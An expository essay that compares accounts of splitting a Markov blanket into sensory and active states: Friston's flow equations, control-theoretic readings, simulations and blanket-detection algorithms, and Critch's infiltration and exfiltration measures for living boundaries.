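# Splitting a Markov blanket into sensory and active states as a model of agency

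## Markov blankets, influence and the proposal to split the boundary

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that statistically separates the inside of a system from the outside. Once you know the state of the blanket, learning about the outside tells you nothing more about the inside. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in 1988 for probability models. Since about 2012, the neuroscientist Karl Friston has applied it to cells, brains and other things that keep themselves distinct from their surroundings. He divides the blanket into *sensory states*, which the outside influences directly but the inside does not, and *active states*, which the inside influences directly but the outside does not. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has drawn a similar line through the boundaries of living things.

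An account of agency has to say where the agent stops and its environment begins, and which interactions between them are perception and which are action. Splitting the Markov blanket is attractive because it seems to answer both questions in a few lines of mathematics. Whether it does so depends on distinguishing two similar-sounding ideas, statistical dependence and direct influence.

### Conditional independence and Pearl's blanket

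Two variables X and Y are conditionally independent given a third variable Z if p(x, y | z) = p(x | z) p(y | z) for every value of Z. In the standard example, which Pearl (2014) uses in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, the season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler each wet the pavement, and a wet pavement gets slippery. Suppose the pavement is slippery 80% of the time when it is wet and 10% of the time when it is dry. Learning that it rained then makes it more likely that the pavement is slippery. But if you already know the pavement is wet, the probability is 80% whether or not it rained. Rain and slipperiness are therefore dependent, but conditionally independent given wetness.

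Pearl draws such a model as a Bayesian network, a graph without loops in which an arrow runs from each variable (the "parent") to the variables it affects (its "children"). A node's Markov blanket consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. For rain, these are the season, the wet pavement and the sprinkler. Within any one season the sprinkler is independent of rain, but it belongs in the blanket because both affect the pavement. If the pavement is wet and the sprinkler was off, it almost certainly rained. A common effect of two causes is called a *collider*, and knowing its value makes the causes dependent on each other even if they were independent before.

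Markov blankets were originally meant to save work. In *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues describe a network with eighteen hidden variables, one of which has a blanket of six. A statistician who wants to estimate that variable needs those six and can ignore the rest. But the statistician has to pick the variable first. Slipperiness, for example, has a blanket of wetness alone, while rain has a different one, and the network contains as many blankets as there are nodes to start from.

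A further limitation, which matters more for the split, is that patterns of independence do not, in general, fix the direction of the arrows. Suppose a graph contains only rain, wetness and slipperiness, with rain causing wetness and wetness causing slipperiness. Reversing both arrows gives an absurd account of weather, but the reversed graph fits exactly the same probabilities. Pearl's explanation is that notions such as influence and control "reside outside the province of probability theory" and come from what we know or assume about mechanisms. Calling a blanket state sensory or active is a claim about direction, so anyone who wants to divide a blanket this way must get the direction from something other than the blanket.

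### Flow, noise and the steady state

Friston gets it from equations of motion. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, set out the usual starting point:

dx/dt = f(x) + ω

Here x lists every variable, inside and out. The function f(x) is the *flow*, the deterministic part of the motion, which depends only on the present state. The term ω is random noise without memory. If we ran a very large number of copies of the system at once, the share of copies in each state would change over time. In many systems these shares eventually settle into a fixed distribution, called the *steady-state density*, although the individual copies keep moving.

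Millidge and colleagues illustrate this with cream in coffee. The cream ends up evenly spread whether you leave the cup alone or keep stirring in one direction. A single photograph would look the same in both cases, but the stirred liquid is going round. The *solenoidal flow* is the part of a flow that circulates in this way, along contours of equal probability, and it leaves the steady-state density unchanged.

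In this setting, "x directly influences y" means that the rate of change of y, given by f, depends on x when all other current variables are held fixed. The steady-state density determines whether x and y are dependent or conditionally independent. A small Gaussian example is enough to show that direct influence and statistical dependence need not coincide.

The *precision matrix* of a Gaussian distribution is the inverse of its covariance matrix, which records how the variables vary together. A zero in the precision matrix means that the two corresponding variables are independent given all the others. In *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*, Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021) take one external variable η, one blanket variable b and one internal variable μ, in that order, with a precision matrix Π whose rows are (2, 1, 0), (1, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 2). The zeros in the corners make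 b a Markov blanket between η and μ. Inverting Π gives a correlation of one third between η and μ, which vanishes when b is fixed.

For a Gaussian steady state centred on zero, with noise of constant strength, a linear flow has the form −(Γ + Q)Πx. Γ is half the covariance of the noise. Q is an antisymmetric matrix (swapping its rows and columns reverses every sign) that supplies the solenoidal part of the flow, and any choice of Q leaves the density unchanged. Setting Q to zero gives the left-hand system below. Da Costa and colleagues construct the right-hand system.

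| Flow of | Without circulation | With circulation |
|---|---|---|
| outside, η | −η − 0.5b | −η − 1.5b − 2μ |
| blanket, b | −0.5η − b − 0.5μ | −0.5η − b − 0.5μ |
| inside, μ | −0.5b − μ | 2η + 0.5b − μ |

Both systems have the same steady-state density, with the same zero in the same corner. On the left, outside and inside affect each other only through b. On the right, they act on each other directly, and with coefficients of 2 these are the strongest influences in the system. No number of snapshots of the systems' states would let you tell them apart. Da Costa and colleagues give the example only in a brief remark, but it shows that a blanket need not block direct influence between inside and outside. It also shows that some blankets cannot be split into sensory and active states. In both systems, inside and outside each influence b directly, so b is neither sensory nor active.

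The absence of direct influence between inside and outside also doesn't imply that they are conditionally independent given the boundary. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) studied weakly coupled linear systems in which inside and outside interact only through sensory and active states. Such systems generally lack the conditional independence, because fluctuations travel around loops of influence and leave inside and outside correlated even when the sensory and active states are known. Aguilera and colleagues compare this to the distinction in neuroscience between anatomical connectivity (which regions are linked by fibres) and functional connectivity (which regions' activity rises and falls together).

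Pearl's recipe of parents and children doesn't support the inference either. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) concede in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* that it doesn't carry over simply. In a dynamical system, a variable's parents are earlier states and its children are later states, whereas the steady-state density covers states at a single time.

When variables are not jointly Gaussian, a correlation of zero does not guarantee independence, so researchers use *conditional mutual information* instead. It measures how much information X provides about Y, on average, once Z is known, and it is zero exactly when X and Y are conditionally independent given Z.

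### The four-part loop

A bacterium illustrates the proposal. Chemicals in the water act on receptors at the cell's surface, and the receptors change the chemistry of the interior. The interior drives a motor that turns the flagella and moves the cell. This changes the cell's surroundings, which act on the receptors in turn. The receptors are the sensory states and the motor is the active state.

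Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, describes the same loop in a cell, with the membrane's surface as the sensory part and the protein filaments beneath it as the active part. He classifies blanket states as sensory if they are children of external states and as active otherwise.

What gives the proposal its content is the arrows it leaves out. Friston (2019), in *A free energy principle for a particular physics*, excludes four direct influences:

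- the outside on the interior;
- the interior on the outside;
- the outside on the motor;
- the interior on the receptors.

We can call the resulting pattern a *directed interface*. As Bruineberg and colleagues point out, Friston lets sensors and motors influence each other, lets sensors act back on the outside, and lets motors act back on the interior, all of which other models of the loop between sensing and acting often omit. An arrow can also be missing without undoing the separation between interior and outside. *Markov Blankets in the Brain* (2020) gives the example of active states that sensory states do not influence, but warns that adding arrows can undo the separation. A real bacterium takes in food and gets rid of waste, so anyone applying the scheme to one must either count the pores and pumps in its membrane as part of the blanket or leave that exchange out.

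The scheme also doesn't determine which side is the agent. Millidge and colleagues observe that the mathematics is symmetric between internal and external states. Exchanging the two labels also swaps the sensory and active states. The motor becomes the surface at which the pond senses the bacterium, and the receptors become the means by which the pond acts on it. Most people would say that the bacterium is the agent and the pond isn't, and they may well be right, but the loop alone doesn't provide a basis for that judgment.

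### A property of the system or of the description?

Friston argued in 2013 that blankets are almost inevitable wherever forces are short-range, because distant things can then affect each other only through what lies between them. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, tested this in a simulated chemical mixture where round spots grow, divide, compete and die. For each spot, Pearson compared the concentration of one chemical in the core with its concentration in a ring just outside. The two concentrations shared 0.075 nats of information (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms).

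A good blanket should bring that figure close to zero. Pearson's main candidate was the net flow of the two chemicals across the spot's edge, but conditioning on it raised the figure to 0.130. The flow depends on the concentrations on both sides, which makes it a collider, like the wet pavement. Conditioning on the concentrations at the edge lowered the figure, but only to 0.061. A band of the surrounding mixture about as thick as a spot's radius did separate the interior from the region beyond, and Pearson adds that any short-range field would do the same. So whether the spot has a blanket depends on which variables the investigator includes in the blanket.

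The direction of exchange raises a similar worry. In all of the roughly 96,000 observations, one chemical flowed into the spot and the other flowed out. Pearson's procedure identifies a spot as a region poor in the first chemical and rich in the second, which makes these directions of flow almost inevitable. Pearson therefore gives little weight to the asymmetry, which might otherwise help tell a sensory channel from an active one.

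The dispute is therefore over whether the split is a property of the system or of someone's chosen description of it. There are four main views. Friston and colleagues treat it as a physical fact about influence, so the equations of motion determine which boundary states are sensory and which are active. Critch treats it as a pair of information channels across a living boundary, one inward and one outward, and proposes measuring how much information crosses by other routes. In models of decision-making such as partially observable Markov decision processes, where an agent chooses actions based on past observations of a hidden state, the modeller stipulates the interface. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) does this in the language of blankets, with actions as the active states and observations as the sensory ones. Bruineberg and colleagues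 hold that blankets in Pearl's sense, and any labels attached to them, belong to the modeller's description, and that finding them in the system itself takes further assumptions that the mathematics does not provide.

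## The view that the split is a physical fact about influence

On this view, a system's equations of motion determine which boundary states are sensory and which are active. The classification depends on what makes each state change, not on who is studying the system or why, so two investigators who agree on the equations must also agree on the labels.

Pearl showed that probabilities alone can't supply the direction of an influence, so a theory has to include it from the start. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, do this by starting with equations of motion, in which "states cause their motion". The split is part of their larger theory, the free energy principle, on which anything that persists behaves as if it were inferring the causes of its sensory states. They compare the principle to Hamilton's principle of least action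 in mechanics, a general description of how things move that no experiment on a particular ball could refute. But an experiment could, at least in principle, settle whether a given cell or robot has the pattern of influence that the theory starts from, by holding everything else fixed, pushing on the outside, and seeing which boundary states start to change differently.

### From one test to four equations

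Under Friston's 2013 test, a blanket state is sensory if it is a child of an external state and active otherwise. The test therefore classifies every state in any blanket, although one of the two groups may be empty.

The test covers influence from only one side of the boundary. It therefore classifies the single boundary variable in Da Costa and colleagues' example as sensory, even though internal states influence that variable exactly as strongly as external states do. Friston clearly requires more than this, because he also says that internal states do not influence sensory states, but the test does not guarantee this second condition.

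Friston and colleagues later built both conditions into the equations of motion:

- outside: dη/dt = f_η(η, s, a) + ω_η
- sensory: ds/dt = f_s(η, s, a) + ω_s
- active: da/dt = f_a(s, a, μ) + ω_a
- inside: dμ/dt = f_μ(s, a, μ) + ω_μ

The four noise terms are independent of each other. Each flow can depend only on the variables inside its brackets. The table shows the direct influences this permits.

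| Influence of | on outside | on sensory | on active | on inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| outside, η | yes | yes | no | no |
| sensory, s | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| active, a | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| inside, μ | no | no | yes | yes |

"Yes" means only that the influence may exist, and each "no" marks one of the four exclusions that make up the directed interface. The equations for external and sensory states have the same variables in brackets, and so do the equations for active and internal states. The equations therefore divide the states into an outer half (external and sensory) and an inner half (active and internal). A sensory state differs from an external one only in that it can influence the inner half, and an active state differs from an internal one only in that it can influence the outer half.

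Friston and colleagues call this perhaps the simplest pattern that guarantees a Markov blanket, given certain restrictions on solenoidal flow, though other researchers dispute how widely the guarantee holds. Friston and colleagues also define sensory and active states by drawing one statistical boundary around the internal states and a second around that boundary.

### Why two kinds of boundary state

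*A free energy principle for a particular physics* concedes that dividing the blanket into sensory and active states "may sound a bit arbitrary" and defends the division as the smallest set of independencies that allows us to talk about things at all. The 2022 paper argues more modestly that four sets make the smallest partition that allows one-way coupling with the blanket, which I think is the better defense.

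*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) uses three sets of states, with an outside η, an inside μ and a single undivided boundary b. The flow of the outside depends on η and b, the flow of the inside depends on b and μ, and the flow of the boundary depends on all three. Inside and outside still have no direct contact, but because both can influence the whole boundary, the equations can't express that a receptor is directly influenced by the outside and not by the inside. Dividing the boundary into sensory and active blocks is enough to express this.

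So if you want a model in which influence runs inward along one route and outward along another, you need to split the boundary. This is a good reason for the split if you want direction in the model, but it doesn't show that everything with a boundary has a direction to represent. It also doesn't support the monograph's claim that talk about things requires four sets, because Beck and Ramstead do so at length with three. They add that a blanket "merely indicates a possible partitioning of the system into two interacting subsystems".

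### Acting through the sense organs

In the table, sensory states may influence the outside, which many readers will find odd. Friston and colleagues ask whether we can act on the world through our sense organs, and they answer yes. Muscles, secretory organs and the moving filaments of a cell mostly lie beneath a layer of receptors, so an organism does much of its acting on the world through that layer. When you push a door open, your arm muscles move it through the skin of your palm, which is full of receptors.

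Friston's cell works in the same way: the active filaments, made of actin, push on the sensory membrane, and the membrane displaces the water. An influence can therefore run from inside to active, from active to sensory, and only then to the outside. Da Costa and colleagues use the same assignment for a bacillus. (Bacteria have relatives of actin rather than actin itself, so their drawing is best taken as a picture of a generic cell.)

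The labels therefore describe what influences a state, whatever the organ is for, so "active" does not mean "in contact with the world" and "sensory" does not mean "passive". *Markov Blankets in the Brain* warns that the words are "simply names for statistical constructs". For a muscle to count as active, the world must affect it only through sensory states. The resistance of a heavy door, for example, must reach the muscle through the skin, bone and tendon.

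### What the split earns: autonomous states

Friston and colleagues group the active and internal states as *autonomous states*. The name fits in a narrow sense, because the outside can influence these states only through the sensory states. The autonomous and sensory states together make up the "particle", their word for the thing that has the boundary.

The grouping matters because of an argument that Friston gives in his 2013 paper. Write α for the autonomous states. Leaving circulation aside, and with noise of constant strength, the flow at steady state climbs towards more probable configurations of the whole system:

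f_α = Γ_α ∇_α log p(η, s, a, μ)

Here Γ_α is half the covariance of the noise, and ∇_α is the gradient, the direction in which the quantity after it rises fastest as α varies. The external states appear on the right-hand side, but the left-hand side does not depend on them, so averaging both sides over the external states, given the present values of s, a and μ, leaves the left-hand side unchanged.

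On the right, the logarithm is a sum of log p(s, a, μ) and log p(η | s, a, μ). The gradient of the second term averages to zero, because the probabilities of all the possible external states add up to one whatever α is. This leaves

f_α = Γ_α ∇_α log p(s, a, μ)

The internal and active states tend to move towards the configurations that the particle most often occupies. If something knocks the particle into an unusual state, these states tend to bring it back, although nothing outside influences them directly. Friston says that they behave as if they knew where they were among external states that are hidden from them.

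The averaging step works only for states whose flow does not depend on the external states, η. The flow of an undivided boundary does depend on η, so without the split the argument would cover only the internal states. Separating out the active states extends the argument to them. This is the split's clearest contribution to the theory, and it allows Friston and his collaborators to describe the active states as doing something for the system.

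### Active states as control

Da Costa and colleagues turn this description into control theory. They take a Gaussian steady state centred on zero and ask what the active state will be, on average, for a given sensory state. The answer is a linear rule:

a(s) = Σ_as Σ_s⁻¹ s

where Σ_s is the variance of the sensory state and Σ_as is its covariance with the active state. Suppose that both states have a variance of 1 and that their covariance is −0.8. Then the expected active state is −0.8s, so that when the sensory state is one unit too high, the active state is on average 0.8 units low.

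Minimising a cost function gives the same number. If the weights are the entries of the inverse covariance matrix, the cost is proportional to s² + 1.6sa + a², which for fixed s is smallest at a = −0.8s. The full version also includes the internal states, and Da Costa and colleagues call its matrix of weights K. They interpret zero as the set point, the cost as a penalty for being away from it, and the entries of K as *control gains*, which determine how strongly a controller responds to each deviation. Biologists call this kind of regulation homeostasis.

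Engineers usually want a controller to respond to more than the present error, and the most common design is PID (proportional, integral and derivative) control. A PID cruise control responds to how far the car is from the chosen speed, how much error has built up over time, and how fast the error is changing. Da Costa and colleagues say that more than 90% of controllers in engineered systems are either PID or PI, which leaves out the derivative.

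To recover it, they replace the single sensory process with a chain of processes, each driving the one before it. In a chain of three, the links represent the integral of a signal, the signal itself and its derivative. If the sensory state is a linear function of the chain, substituting that function into the cost gives a penalty on deviations in all three, weighted by the integral, proportional and derivative gains. These gains follow from the steady-state density and from how the chain reproduces the sensory process, so nobody has to tune them. One link gives integral control, and two give proportional-integral control. The derivation requires that the sensory process can be represented by such a chain. The theory is well developed for Gaussian processes whose correlation with their own past decays as a finite sum of exponentials, and much less so for others.

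Da Costa and colleagues' simulation illustrates the general case rather than the three-link chain. They ran a linear system with two external variables, one sensory, one active and two internal, and started it from an improbable sensory state. The active state first rose while the sensory state fell. Both then oscillated in shrinking swings, with each rise in the active state bringing a sharp drop in the sensory state, until they settled near zero. The active state lagged slightly behind the sensory state, and they suggest reading this delay as a reaction time. They attribute the pattern to solenoidal flow, which at first carried the active state away from its optimal value but returned the system to its steady state sooner.

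The mean of a Gaussian always minimises a cost function of this kind, so the minimisation that looks like control holds by construction. If the covariance in the small example were +0.8, the "controller" would on average push in the same direction as the deviation and still minimise its cost function perfectly. The algebra is also symmetric, so if a is fixed instead, the expected sensory state minimises the same expression. The calculation uses only the covariances and none of the four flow equations. We therefore need the facts about influence to identify the controller, and the control reading can't supply them.

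Da Costa's 2023 thesis, *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, summarises the result more boldly, saying that active states "control the system back to its stationary state" after any perturbation. It also says that the boundary is properly defined over whole trajectories. The 2021 paper is more guarded about real organisms and calls accounting for empirical data an outstanding challenge. It says a test would require recording an organism's internal states, surroundings, receptors and actuators over time, then checking for conditional independence.

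### Labels in a simulated soup

The first worked case was a simulation too. Friston put 128 small subsystems into what he called a primordial soup. Each had a position, a velocity and three "electrochemical" states, which varied chaotically and responded to the average state of its neighbours, the subsystems within a distance of one. Neighbours repelled each other strongly at close range and attracted each other weakly when their electrochemical states were synchronised. A general pull towards the centre kept the soup together. Friston also stopped a randomly chosen third of the subsystems from influencing the electrochemical states of any other.

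After 2,048 simulated seconds he recorded which subsystems had been neighbours at any time in the last 256. The result is a matrix A, in which column i shows the subsystems that subsystem i influences. From it he computed

B = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. Apply B to any set of subsystems and the first term picks out their children, the second their parents, and the third the parents of their children. That is Pearl's recipe for a blanket in the form of a matrix.

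The recipe still requires a starting set, so Friston took the principal eigenvector of B, which scores each subsystem by how far it belongs to the most interconnected cluster, and declared the eight highest-scoring subsystems internal. He then used B to find their blanket and applied the 2013 test to divide it, classing blanket subsystems as sensory if the outside influenced them and as active otherwise. The blanket had 38 subsystems, and the remaining 82 were external.

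In the resulting picture, active subsystems surround a small loop of internal subsystems and support the sensory ones further out. Friston compares this to a cytoskeleton beneath a membrane. The layering is less surprising than it looks, because a blanket subsystem counts as sensory if something external came close enough to influence it, and subsystems nearer the edge are more likely to meet that condition.

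I am more worried about where the direction of influence comes from. If one subsystem is within a distance of one of another, the second is equally close to the first, so every one-way influence in A must come from the subsystems that Friston had silenced. An active subsystem can influence an external one without being influenced in return only if the external one belongs to the silenced third. Even those subsystems are only partly silenced, because they still repel their neighbours mechanically. Friston's procedure also doesn't check the second condition. It silenced none of the internal subsystems, so they influenced any sensory subsystem that came within range, contrary to the later equations.

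Friston then tested whether the arrangement depended on each kind of subsystem. He silenced the active, sensory or internal subsystems and ran the soup for another 512 seconds. The arrangement held when none were silenced. When the active subsystems were silenced, they soon left the interior and the sensory ones moved in. Silenced sensory subsystems drifted into the surroundings. Silencing the internal subsystems did the most damage, and they migrated out through the blanket.

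These lesions show that the structure depends on communication among its parts. They are weaker evidence for the sensory and active labels, because all three lesions broke the structure up and so don't distinguish sensing from acting. Friston had also already found that silenced subsystems end up at the periphery of the soup wherever they start, which is roughly what happened to the lesioned ones.

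Friston also found that the electrochemical activity of the inside predicted the movements of some external subsystems. Five of the 82 external subsystems scored higher than any of them did when he reversed the external movements in time. As he points out, this leaves open whether the inside was registering those movements or causing them.

Friston also acknowledges that the soup contains many other blankets. An animal's blanket encloses those of its organs, which enclose those of its cells. He conjectures that living things have blankets with unusually low entropy, meaning they stay within a narrow range of states, but he did not use this to select the blanket in the soup, and he chose the number eight himself.

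### Neurons and other particles

*Markov Blankets in the Brain* offers the realist better material, because its equations come from models that neuroscientists already use for other purposes. In one of them, each neuron has a voltage and a conductance, which measures how readily its ion channels pass current. Take the conductance of the receiving neuron as the inside and that of the sending neuron as the outside. The equations for the receiving neuron are then

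da/dt = μ and dμ/dt = (Aσ(s) − 2μ − a/τ)/τ

where σ converts a voltage into a firing rate, A is the strength of the connection and τ is a time constant. The receiving neuron's voltage, a, changes only with its own conductance, so it is active. The sending neuron's voltage, s, changes only with that neuron's conductance, so it is sensory. All four forbidden influences are absent, and nobody had to remove them by hand.

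The boundary differs from the anatomical one because the sensory state is the voltage of a different cell. The paper warns that its blankets don't simply correspond to the membranes of neurons. The equations for the two neurons also have the same form, so starting from the sending neuron reverses all the labels. A realist can accept that the labels depend on which states are chosen as internal, because the equations determine the other labels once that choice is made.

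The classic Hodgkin–Huxley model of a single neuron also fits. The external state is the electrophysiologist, the sensory state is the current that he or she injects, the active state is the membrane's voltage, and the internal states are the ion channels. The current affects the channels only by changing the voltage, which opens or closes them. The four equations allow a sensory state to influence internal states through an active state in this way.

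The same paper applies the partition to any object that obeys Newton's second law. A particle's position changes only with its own momentum, and its momentum changes with a force that depends on its position and the positions of other particles. Its position is therefore active, its momentum is internal, and the positions of the others are sensory, which means that a billiard ball has active states. This example may be the best case for calling the split a physical fact, since the asymmetry between position and momentum doesn't depend on anyone's interests.

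In Friston and colleagues' scheme, a particle's internal states can stand in for beliefs about the outside only if it has more active states than sensory ones, and more internal states than sensory ones. A neuron with a single voltage and thousands of inputs doesn't obviously meet this requirement. It has the partition, but it would take further work to justify interpreting its internal states as inferring what is outside.

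At larger scales the assignments become looser. For two connected columns of the cerebral cortex, *Markov Blankets in the Brain* treats the superficial pyramidal cells of one as active and the deep pyramidal cells of the other as sensory, based on which cell types connect across columns. For whole networks of brain regions, it treats the visual networks as internal and the sensorimotor network as external, but says that the reverse is equally valid and that readers should not take the anatomy too seriously. In every case the paper starts from known connections or equations. Where these are not known, as in most practical settings, it says that someone has to estimate them first.

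### Algorithms that look for blankets

Beck and Ramstead try to find the boundary from data. Their algorithm takes measurements of many small elements over time and labels each element at each moment as environment, boundary or internal. It uses a simplified model with one group of hidden variables for each label. The matrix that updates these variables from one moment to the next has zeros in the blocks that would let the environment and the inside influence each other directly. An element's label may change, but it can't go from internal to environment without first being boundary. The algorithm alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the hidden variables, and Beck and Ramstead keep the best-scoring of at least ten runs.

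Beck and Ramstead's algorithm can handle things that exchange matter with their surroundings because its labels can move. In 2013 Friston wrote that a candle flame can't have a Markov blanket, because the flow of gas destroys any pattern among its molecules almost at once. When trained on 200 simulated flames travelling along a fuse, the algorithm labelled the flame as the object and gave it a boundary with a front and a back. Whether a flame has a blanket depends on whether you require the blanket to keep the same elements over time.

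The result was less clear for Newton's cradle, the desk toy with five hanging balls. An older method, which works from the forces between fixed elements, always found one object centred on the middle ball. The new algorithm most often labelled the moving balls as the object and the stationary ones as the environment, with a boundary that existed only briefly around collisions. Its second most common labelling treated the stationary balls as the boundary between an object on one side and an environment on the other. Beck and Ramstead point out that people also see the toy in both ways, but the boundary differs between the two even though the physics is the same.

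Any system contains an enormous number of blankets, so they need an extra principle to choose among them. They use parsimony, by which the best partition is the one that gives the simplest description of the whole system. They deny that the resulting objects have "some kind of metaphysical significance".

Possati (2026), in *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, adds a designer's requirements to the score. For a cup, the boundary consists of the wall, the rim and the handle. When the physical data are weak, the requirements largely determine what kind of boundary the method finds, and when the data are uninformative, the requirements alone determine it.

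Neither algorithm divides the boundary into sensory and active states, but Beck and Ramstead explain what you could compute if you had the division. From the joint history of the two kinds of state, you could work out the probability of each action given past sensory states, which reinforcement learning calls the agent's *policy*, and also a "policy" for the environment. But Beck and Ramstead describe active states as those that directly influence the outside and sensory states as those that directly influence the inside, whereas Friston and colleagues define both by what influences *them*. The skin of your palm, which pushes on the door and also informs the nervous system, is both active and sensory by Beck and Ramstead's description, but can be purely sensory under the four equations.

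### A partition for robots

Engineers can draw the split more easily because they build the boundary themselves. In *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, de Vries (2026) proposes the four-part scheme as a basis for robots, using a robot football team as the example. Sensor readings are the sensory states, control signals are the active states, and the robot's internal states encode a probability distribution over what is happening around it. To act, the robot forms a distribution over sequences of future control signals, favouring those that should lead to preferred or informative outcomes. It then draws the next signal from that distribution and sends it to the motors. The paper is theoretical and does not benchmark the approach against other methods.

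De Vries repeats the argument about autonomous states. The paper assumes that the robot's inside and its environment are conditionally independent given the sensory and control states, and infers that the environment does not directly influence the inside or the controls. That doesn't follow, as the circulating system from Da Costa and colleagues shows. The assumption also doesn't cover what influences the controls.

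A robot's builder can wire the machine so that information about the surroundings reaches the controls only through the sensors. But whether the outside directly influences the control state still depends on which variable counts as the control state. The outside does not directly influence the command sent to the knee motor, but someone leaning on the leg does directly influence the angle of the knee.

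## The view that the split is two information channels across a living boundary

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, treats the boundary as a matter of degree, because a membrane with a slow leak is still a membrane and a robot is still distinct from the room when someone leans on its leg. He defines a living boundary as an "approximate directed Markov blanket". It is approximate because some information may cross by the wrong route, and directed because one part of the boundary carries influence outward and another part carries it inward. He proposes a number to measure the leakage in each direction.

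*«Boundaries», Part 1* (Critch, 2022) gives cell membranes, skin, garden fences, computer firewalls and national borders as examples of boundaries. Each separates a living system from its surroundings in a way that outsiders can also recognise. Critch prefers "living system" to "agent" because a country whose government is at war with itself may have a border without behaving much like an agent.

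### One world in four parts

Critch starts by representing the whole world as a Markov chain, a sequence of states in which each state depends, with some randomness, only on the one before it. Each state is a complete description of the actual world, not someone's simplified model of it. Critch acknowledges that a single sequence of moments ignores relativity and quantum mechanics, but doubts that this undermines the concept.

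He then factors the state into the viscera V, the boundary and the environment E, and factors the boundary into an active part A and a passive part P. The viscera primarily control the active part, which we can interpret as the system's actions, and the environment primarily controls the passive part, which we can interpret as its perceptions. The factoring is one-to-one, so every state of the world corresponds to exactly one combination of values for V, A, P and E. The four variables needn't be regions of space.

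A causal graph in Pearl's style gives the direction of influence, with arrows running from each moment to the next. The graph must also exclude, at least approximately, the four influences that Friston and colleagues' flow equations exclude: no arrow runs from E to the next V or A, or from V to the next P or E. Critch also requires the boundary and viscera to carry out together a decision-making process that keeps the arrangement going, a requirement with no counterpart in those equations.

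### Infiltration and exfiltration

Writing a prime for the value at the next step, Critch defines

Infiltration = Agg I((V′, A′); E | V, A, P)

Exfiltration = Agg I((P′, E′); V | A, P, E)

I is conditional mutual information, and Agg is a way of combining the values across time steps, such as an average or a maximum. Infiltration is the information that the environment provides about the system's next viscera and actions, given its present viscera, actions and perceptions. Exfiltration is the information that the viscera provide about the next perceptions and environment, given the present actions, perceptions and environment.

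A world of four bits is enough to see the first measure at work. At each step:

- E′ is a fresh toss of a fair coin;
- P′ copies E, like a sensor;
- A′ copies V;
- V′ copies P with probability 0.8, and copies E directly with probability 0.2.

The last line contains the leak. In one step out of five, the environment writes on the viscera without going through the sensor.

Suppose the sensor now reads 0. If you don't know E, you expect V′ to be 1 only when the leak occurs and E happens to be 1, which has probability 0.1, so your uncertainty about V′ is 0.469 bits. If you learn that E is 0, you know that V′ will be 0. If you learn that E is 1, V′ will be 1 with probability 0.2, and your uncertainty is 0.722 bits. These two cases are equally likely, so your average uncertainty after learning E is 0.361 bits. The difference, 0.108 bits per step, is the infiltration. It is the same when the sensor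 reads 1, and A′ contributes nothing because you already know V. Infiltration would be zero without the leak and one bit if V′ always copied E. Exfiltration is zero in all these cases because nothing outside depends on V.

Both measures are computed from one time step to the next, so they don't require inside and outside to be independent at a single instant. A signal that came in through the sensors can leave the two correlated after the sensors' state has changed.

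The two measures also miss some kinds of connection. If the example is changed so that one fresh coin flip sets both V′ and E′, the inside and outside match at every step. But the present E does not help predict the next V, and the present V does not help predict the next E, so both measures are zero. Critch writes that when both are zero, "a perfect information boundary exists". That is true only if the randomness acting on the inside is also independent of the randomness acting on the outside, a condition Friston and colleagues stipulate for their noise terms.

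### Decision rules and situation rules

Critch next asks when we can describe a system as deciding for itself. A *decision rule* is any function that takes the present V, A and P and returns probabilities for the next V and A. The actual probabilities may also depend on E, so a decision rule describes the system but leaves out any direct effect of the environment on it.

The description is perfect only if the rule gives the true probabilities whatever the environment is doing. In that case, knowing E in addition to V, A and P doesn't improve predictions of what the system does next, which is what zero infiltration means. So if there is any infiltration, every decision rule is at least slightly wrong.

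Critch suggests one way to measure the rule's error, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average extra surprise from predicting with the rule instead of the true probabilities. Averaged over time, the best possible rule's error by this measure is exactly the infiltration. In the four-bit world, the best rule gives V′ a 0.9 probability of matching the sensor, and its predictions are 0.108 bits per step worse than those of a forecaster who can also see E.

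A small error shows that the rule predicts the system well, whether or not the system decides well. The rule might update beliefs by Bayes' theorem and then search for a good enough option, or it might be a neural network with no recognisable beliefs.

Critch's account involves survival because it requires one rule to fit the system over a stretch of time. The boundary has to hold for that long, and the system's choices must not destroy the conditions under which the rule describes it. If an animal's usual rule leads it off a cliff, for example, the rule will soon stop describing the animal.

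The *situation rule*, the counterpart for the environment, takes A, P and E and returns probabilities for the next P and E. It can be perfect only if exfiltration is zero. The organism can last only if this rule also keeps working, and Critch offers this condition as a definition of having a niche.

Critch's account of persistence differs from Friston's, though their diagrams are nearly identical. Critch doubts that organisms minimise surprise, or anything else. He thinks that many of them settle for what is good enough, and that treating them as minimisers leaves out the trade-offs they make to save energy for other goals. He argues that organisms exist because they tend to perpetuate their own functioning as decision-makers.

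### The part that a different decision would change

Decision theory compares what would happen if you took different actions. This requires picking out a part of the world, imagining it different and letting everything else work as usual. Critch (2022) identifies that part as the active boundary in *«Boundaries», Part 3b*. The undivided boundary would not work because it also includes the sensor readings. A driver who wonders what would have happened if she had braked imagines a different action, with the traffic light the same color as before.

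The hard cases are those where the boundary fails, such as the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma. Two identical decision-makers each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate with the other or betray it. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but because they are identical they will choose alike, and both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Critch argues that no Markov blanket makes one twin independent of an environment that contains the other, so each should treat the pair as a single organism for this decision. This agrees with functional decision theory, in which you choose the output of a procedure wherever it is running.

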